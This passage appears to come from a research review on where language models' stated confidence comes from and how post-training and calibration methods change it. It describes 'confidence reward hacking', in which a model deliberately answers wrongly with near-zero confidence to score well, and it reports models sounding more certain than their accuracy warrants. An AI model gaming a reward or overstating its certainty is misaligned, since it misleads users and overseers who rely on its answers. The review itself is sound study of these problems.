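3. For each document, the researchers calculate a gradient, which describes how the model's internal numbers would have to change to predict that document better. They calculate another gradient for the whole exchange from the first step.
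4. They compare the two gradients.

The comparison uses cosine similarity:

influence = (g₁ · g₂) ÷ (|g₁| × |g₂|),

where g₁ is the document's gradient and g₂ is the exchange's. The result is close to 1 if training on the document would push the model in almost the same direction as training on the exchange, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. A negative value means that they conflict.

For the question "What genre is Foxy Brown?", a document from the confidence set scored above 0.3 for OLMo-7B, although it was unrelated to Foxy Brown. But single scores are noisy, so Xia and colleagues compared every document in the confidence set with every document in the content set. They then divided the number of comparisons in which the content document scored higher by the number in which it scored lower.

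| Model | Ratio, pretraining documents | Ratio, post-training documents | Ratio, both together | Share of comparisons won by content, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

The last column, derived from the ratios, shows that neither set dominates. With pretraining documents alone, the content set won only 53% of comparisons for OLMo2-7B. Most of that model's apparent reliance on content comes from its post-training data. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but only one of the three models had more than 7 billion parameters.

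The method may also measure influence on more than the confidence figure, because the exchange's gradient covers the question, the answer and the request as well. When the researchers left out the confidence figure, the combined ratios barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the rest of the exchange largely determines the ratio. If so, the ratio shows little about why the model wrote 0.9 rather than 0.6.

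Xia and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Ten documents per set is a tiny sample of the training data, and a search for matching words misses documents that make the same point in different words. One document can contain both relevant facts and confidence language. Influence scores for individual documents sometimes fail to predict what happens when researchers retrain a model without those documents. In addition, the pretraining search covered the Dolma 1.7 dataset, whereas OLMo 2's main pretraining mixture came mostly from DataComp-LM's web text, so the model may never have trained on some of the retrieved documents.

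Even a perfect score would not show whether the influence was harmful, because a model could learn to answer such a request with a number from either well-calibrated forecasts or random percentages.

### Signs of an internal estimate

Copying alone can't explain why a model gives different confidence ratings for different answers to the same kind of question. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examined how Gemma 3 27B computes its ratings. Each prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own short answer, a line break and then a request for a rating. The model processes text from left to right, so its internal activity at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

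The researchers copied the model's activity at the line break from a question where it had low confidence into one where it had high confidence. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised its stated confidence. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused no such shift, so the activity seems to carry information about confidence as well as the answer's content.

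Another experiment tested whether the model works out its confidence only when it has to write a rating. Blocking the model from looking back at the question and answer at that point changed the first token of the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. With a shorter prompt, blocking the line break changed it in about 21%. The model therefore seems to evaluate an answer as soon as it is complete and retrieve the result later.

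Stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 71% of the time, counting ties as half, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, so it wasn't simply a translation of those probabilities.

A model can contain better information about its own accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. Miao and Ungar asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B questions without mentioning confidence, and found a pattern of internal activity that closely tracked how often it got each one right (r = 0.80). This pattern was almost unrelated to the one behind the model's stated confidence. In a further test, the two patterns were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence (cosine similarity up to 0.26). When it had to solve the problem and rate itself in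 the same reply, they pointed in partly opposite directions at some stages of processing (as low as −0.63).

### Does confidence affect what models do?

If stated confidence reflects a real internal estimate, it should be related to the model's decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this by first measuring each model's confidence on multiple-choice questions, then giving it the option to decline them. GPT-4o's answer probability predicted which questions it would decline far better than question difficulty or subject did. The model was equally likely to decline or answer when this probability, corrected for overconfidence, was about 77%.

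In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also changed an internal pattern linked to confidence. The model declined 28.2% of questions without any change, as many as 66.5% when they pushed the pattern towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence.

This intervention is weaker evidence than the size of its effect suggests. The researchers found the pattern by comparing questions that differed in the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. Strengthening such a pattern could make the model decline less often even if the pattern had little to do with whether the answer was right.

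A later study examined what stated confidence predicts. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

gap = chance that a kept answer scores higher than a withdrawn one − chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

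Stated confidence predicted the model's later decision better than it predicted the truth. Across four models and two sets of questions, the median gap was 0.13 for confidence stated on a scale of verbal categories, but only 0.02 for answer probability.

A model that kept every answer above a certain level of confidence could still show a positive gap, because its decisions would follow its confidence by definition. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the model's decisions but barely predicted whether the answer was right. This suggests that the internal signal is partly a tendency to keep an answer.

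A model's decisions don't always follow its stated confidence, though. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models with penalties for wrong answers like those Kalai and colleagues propose. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99% sure when the penalty is 100.

The models kept answering almost everything. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 67%. With penalties of 10 or more, it made the choice implied by its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Its average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, was −0.54, but would have been −0.09 if a simple program had used its stated confidence to decide when to answer. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model didn't use in its decisions. Telling the models to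 use their confidence made almost no difference.

The conflict between these studies may come partly from the prompts. In the study of declined questions, the researchers sometimes stated the required confidence directly, as in "more than 80%", and GPT-4o declined more questions as this threshold rose. Wang and colleagues instead gave a penalty, and the model had to work out the required confidence from it. But stating the threshold didn't always work either. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 new versions of the prompt, most of which worked much better, and used the best one.

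### Certainty as the default

Other experiments suggest that a model can express doubt in its words but not in its numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on short logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not in the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue box. The facts leave this open, so the model should express doubt.

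When the facts in a puzzle didn't settle the answer, the model still expressed unjustified certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in a sentence and in 27% when it could say "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave the maximum in 80%. The last figure may exaggerate the problem because the rating question was slightly ambiguous, and a model could give the maximum to mean it was completely sure that the facts didn't settle the answer.

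Mazzaccara and colleagues then identified 20 components of the model's internal activity that pushed it towards words such as "might". Suppressing them removed all expressions of doubt from its answers to puzzles where it had correctly hedged. But suppressing the 20 components most linked to certainty left its answers just as certain as before. Certainty seems to be this model's default, which a small set of components can override.

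Strengthening the doubt components had very different effects on the three kinds of answer:

| How the model expressed confidence | Wrongly certain answers | Corrected by strengthening the doubt components |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence with "is" or "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" as an option | 82 | 30 |
| A rating from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The same signal could therefore change the model's wording but hardly ever its numerical rating. When the model was wrongly certain, it gave "5" an average probability of 95%, so the signal could have little effect. These results come from one small model that answered without reasoning first.

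In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar default in numerical confidence. In two models with about 3 billion parameters each, they looked for cases where the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct answer substituted for it. A small group of internal components caused most of the inflated confidence in these cases. For each model, at least eight of the ten most important components were the same across different sets of questions.

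Adjusting those components on all questions, not just these cases, reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B on one set from 0.570 to 0.020. But some of this improvement came from making the model's confidence less informative. A slightly weaker adjustment gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 instead of 0.161). Zhao and colleagues show that a general tendency inflates these models' stated confidence, but they don't show where the models learned it. Both models had already gone through instruction training.

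### An internal signal in learned words

The two accounts are compatible if a model forms an internal signal about its answer but learns from examples which words or numbers express that signal. Incoherent probability language in the training text could then distort how the model states its confidence without changing the signal.

Suppose a model answers 300 questions, 100 at each of three internal levels of confidence. It gets 50% right at the lowest level, 70% at the middle one and 90% at the highest. The table shows the results of different ways training might have taught it to express these levels. The last column is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

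| What the model writes at the three levels | ECE | Right answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 70% and 90% | 0 | 71% |
| 80%, 90% and 95% | 0.18 | 71% |
| The right figure half the time, otherwise one of the three at random | 0.07 | 61% |
| Always 95% | 0.25 | 50% |

Exaggerating confidence ruins calibration, but the stated figures still separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before, so a developer could correct them with a conversion table. Random figures hardly raise the expected calibration error (ECE), but they destroy information that no conversion can recover. A study that measured only ECE could therefore miss much of the damage from random templates. If the model always writes the same number, its stated confidence carries no information, however good its internal signal is.

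Cacioli's fine-tuning experiment fits this combined account, because the same model learned to give informative or uninformative confidence figures depending on its examples. Liu and Cohan's results fit too, since the models they tested mostly kept their epistemic markers in a similar order across subjects, while the confidence behind each marker shifted. One would expect both findings if models learn a rough scale of expressions but don't tie it closely to their own accuracy.

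The combined account covers only a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. An intact internal signal offers less protection when the answer is itself a probability, such as Northgate's chance of winning.

The account also doesn't show which examples taught a model its scale. Most of the models in these experiments had gone through post-training, which could have taught them to sound certain. Miao and Ungar's base models had not, yet their stated confidence was already poorly connected to their accuracy, which suggests that at least part of the problem begins in pretraining. But even accurate text could weaken that connection, as in the example of the forum about obscure musicians.

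## Does post-training override what the web text taught?

People mostly use post-trained models, so incoherent probability language in web text matters in practice only if its effects survive post-training. Each step of post-training can change how a model states confidence. Instruction examples supply phrases for sounding sure or unsure. Preference training rewards whatever tone human or model raters favour, and reinforcement learning can score stated confidence directly.

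Ordinary post-training often makes models sound more certain. Training designed to make their stated confidence more accurate can work quickly, but the improvement usually shrinks on new kinds of questions.

### How preferences discourage hedging

Instruction examples may already favour certainty. Ulmer and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets and found more phrases expressing certainty than doubt in every dataset except Tülu 3. Many of the markers they counted were ambiguous, so this is weak evidence.

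The evidence on preference training is stronger. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's choices between pairs of replies, then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families before and after RLHF. The earlier versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF versions expressed certainty more often.

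To find out why, the researchers gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, followed by answer openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, phrases of certainty 0.82 and phrases of doubt −1.86. The human choices used to train this reward model showed a milder version of the same pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones, so people disliked hedging. They didn't favour emphatic certainty either, since phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. But a plain statement can sound just as certain to a reader. In a separate experiment, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with a phrase of certainty.

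In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in numerical confidence scores. When they attached either a high score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same reply, reward models consistently rated the high-score version better, even for replies that people had rejected. They also found that two models used a wide range of confidence scores before preference training but mostly gave scores near the top afterwards. The effect may not be universal, since Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which numerical confidence became better calibrated after RLHF.

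Newer reward models still penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the reward model from the capital-city experiment and four more recent ones. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this hedge to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When the researchers removed the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged from plain answers, the reward models scored hedged answers higher on questions the models got wrong and plain answers higher on questions they got right. The study didn't train chatbots with these reward models, so it doesn't show how much of the bias a chatbot would learn.

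*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed one model, Llama 3.1 8B, through the stages of the Tülu 3 training recipe. After the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, the model made 852 confident errors, 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% more than after preference training. The model's probabilities for the first token of its answers also became more concentrated at every stage. An excess of certainty phrases in the instruction examples probably doesn't explain this, because Tülu 3 was the exception to that pattern in Ulmer and colleagues' count. These results are about answer probabilities, and they fit Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that preference training damages the calibration of those probabilities.

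Post-training can also create habits that the base model lacks. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examined whether models respond differently when a user's question sounds confident or tentative. None of the base models in four open training pipelines showed a clear difference, but all four final models did.

### Teaching models to state confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, showed that a model can learn from examples to state its confidence. They started with GPT-3, a base model, so the habits they changed came directly from pretraining. GPT-3 first answered about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems of varying difficulty. The researchers labelled each answer with the model's accuracy on that type of problem, so even a correct answer to a rounding problem could be labelled with only 19% confidence. They then fine-tuned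 the model to produce these labels.

The training transferred unevenly. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, the trained model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.4 percentage points. Always stating the one figure that worked best on the training problems would have given a gap of 31.1 points. On multiplication and division, the trained model's gap was 19.0 points, compared with 8.5 for the constant figure.

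Another version of the experiment used words instead of numbers. Five arbitrary names ("john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom") worked very slightly better than five labels from "lowest" to "highest". Web text doesn't rank these names by certainty, so GPT-3 must have learned their order from the new examples. Confidence labels therefore don't need a suitable meaning in the pretraining text. But the model had no earlier ranking of the names to unlearn. A harder test would be to teach a model to write "highest" when it is least sure, then check whether the usual meaning returns in a different kind of conversation.

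With 50 labelled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3's calibration was almost as good as after fine-tuning on thousands. Lin and colleagues consider this tentative evidence that the model learned to express uncertainty it already represented internally.

### Scoring one answer

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, removed the need for example confidence figures. Their method has the model answer a question, then examines the probability it gives to each confidence figure from 0 to 100. It calculates

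loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²,

where qᵢ is the probability of writing the figure i, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It has an 80% chance of writing "90" as its confidence and a 20% chance of writing "50". The answer is wrong, so the loss is

0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.698.

If the model were certain to write "50", the loss would be 0.25, and if it were certain to write "0", the loss would be zero. This wrong answer therefore pushes the model towards lower confidence, while a right answer would push it towards 100.

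Over many similar answers, these pushes balance at the true accuracy. If 60% of the answers are right, stating a confidence of c every time gives an average loss of

0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c² = (c − 0.6)² + 0.24.

This loss is lowest when c is 60%. A loss with this property is a proper scoring rule, but the pretraining loss depends only on which figure the page printed.

Training with ConfTuner took only 2,000 questions and four minutes on four GPUs. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of three models before and after training on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions.

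| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.677 → 0.103 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.372 → 0.174 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.293 → 0.213 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.281 → 0.182 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.575 → 0.272 |

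Llama's improvement carried over almost completely to trivia but barely to StrategyQA. Qwen improved much less overall and not at all on school maths.

The training also carried over only partly to ordinary language. The researchers asked Llama to express its uncertainty in its own words and had GPT-4o convert the wording into percentages. The average ECE for wording fell from 0.191 to 0.148, compared with a fall from 0.277 to 0.108 for stated numbers. On StrategyQA, the ECE for wording rose from 0.110 to 0.172.

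### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers and its stated confidence together, but a badly designed reward may encourage wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and finds that it can happen on real datasets.

Suppose the reward is the negative of the squared error. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets at most −0.24 on average, by stating 60%. It can do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating almost no confidence, which gets almost zero. Adding one point for a correct answer removes this incentive, because the honest strategy then gets 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average. For a model with a probability p of being right, the average is p², so answers that are more likely to be right always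 get a higher average reward. Rewarding correctness alone also encourages good answers, but it gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately. The tests Kalai and colleagues criticize have a similar problem.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, mainly rewarded a different kind of accuracy. Their method compares the confidence a model states in each sentence with how consistently it says the same thing when sampled repeatedly. The model also predicts how well the two will match, and this prediction provides the metacognitive feedback. If a reply's match is better than average, the method multiplies that part of its training signal by 1 + Z, where

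Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)².

If the model predicts a match of 0.9 and the actual match is 0.6, Z is 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2, so training gives more weight to replies whose match the model predicted more accurately.

The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. A score of 1 means the model's stated confidence perfectly matched its consistency.

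| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, average score | Qwen3-8B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning without metacognitive feedback | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Without the feedback, Qwen's score rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on PopQA but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on HaluEval, which tests whether models can detect false statements. With the feedback, it scored at least 0.82 on every dataset, so poor transfer can result from the training method rather than a fixed limit of the model. But a high score doesn't guarantee calibration, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer could score well by stating 100% confidence, which would match its consistency but not its accuracy.

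### Repairs that fell short

The choice of training examples can make a repair fail completely. This happened in the preregistered version of Cacioli's fine-tuning experiment, which left out questions the model usually got wrong. That version also reduced trivia accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

The successful second version, which included those questions, reduced accuracy almost as much, to 49.7%. Its benefit was also smaller on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions not used in training. The chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose by 22 percentage points on trivia, but by only 8 on MMLU.

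*LoVeC* (2025) had Llama 3 8B rate its confidence in individual sentences of longer answers. The model remained severely overconfident after supervised fine-tuning, but preference training that favoured accurate confidence ratings worked much better. Whether preference training causes overconfidence therefore depends on which replies it rewards.

### Has the old habit gone?

The successful repairs suggest that web text could have only a shallow effect on stated confidence. A few thousand examples are unlikely to teach a model much about which of its answers are right, so they probably connect information it already has to better words or numbers. If incoherent pages mainly damaged that connection, developers could repair it with little extra training.

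The failures may also mean that training suppresses an old habit only on questions like those in the training set, and that the habit may return when the topic or wording changes. Qwen's unchanged calibration on school maths is consistent with this, as is Xing and colleagues' finding that further instruction training repaired only part of the damage from junk tweets.

Poor transfer doesn't show that habits from web text have returned, because the model may instead be applying what it learned in post-training too broadly. GPT-3 was too cautious on questions with several right answers, apparently because its training problems had been much harder. Its median accuracy was 21% on the training problems and 65% on the new ones. Qwen's low score on HaluEval also can't simply be a return to its old behaviour, because it scored much higher before the training.

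Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing the repaired model's mistakes with the base model's. If the repaired model returned to the numbers the base model used most often when it faced unfamiliar topics, a lasting effect of pretraining would be likely. If it used the numbers that were common in the repair data, overgeneralization would be a better explanation. None of these studies reports such a comparison. All the models except GPT-3 had also been instruction-tuned before the repair, so even a return to earlier behaviour could reflect that earlier post-training.

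### Attributing a chatbot's overconfidence

Overconfidence in a deployed chatbot is therefore weak evidence of bad web text. If the base model hedges and its RLHF version doesn't, as Zhou and colleagues found, preference training is the more likely cause. If the base model is already overconfident in the same way, pretraining is a plausible cause, but that doesn't show that incoherent pages in particular are responsible. Zhao and colleagues found components that inflate stated confidence in instruction-tuned models, and they suggest looking for these components at each stage of training. Tracing influence back to training documents is less conclusive, since Xia and colleagues found influence from both pretraining and post-training text.

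Good calibration in a chatbot doesn't show that the web text was harmless either, because post-training may have corrected a fault that is still present in the base model. That correction might not extend to forecasts, since the methods described here mostly trained models to judge answers that could already be checked, such as the name of a capital city. Developers could also use a proper scoring rule to train models on forecasts such as Northgate's chance of winning, but they would need the results of many matches. Without such training, a model could be well calibrated on trivia and still base its match forecasts on percentages printed on web pages.
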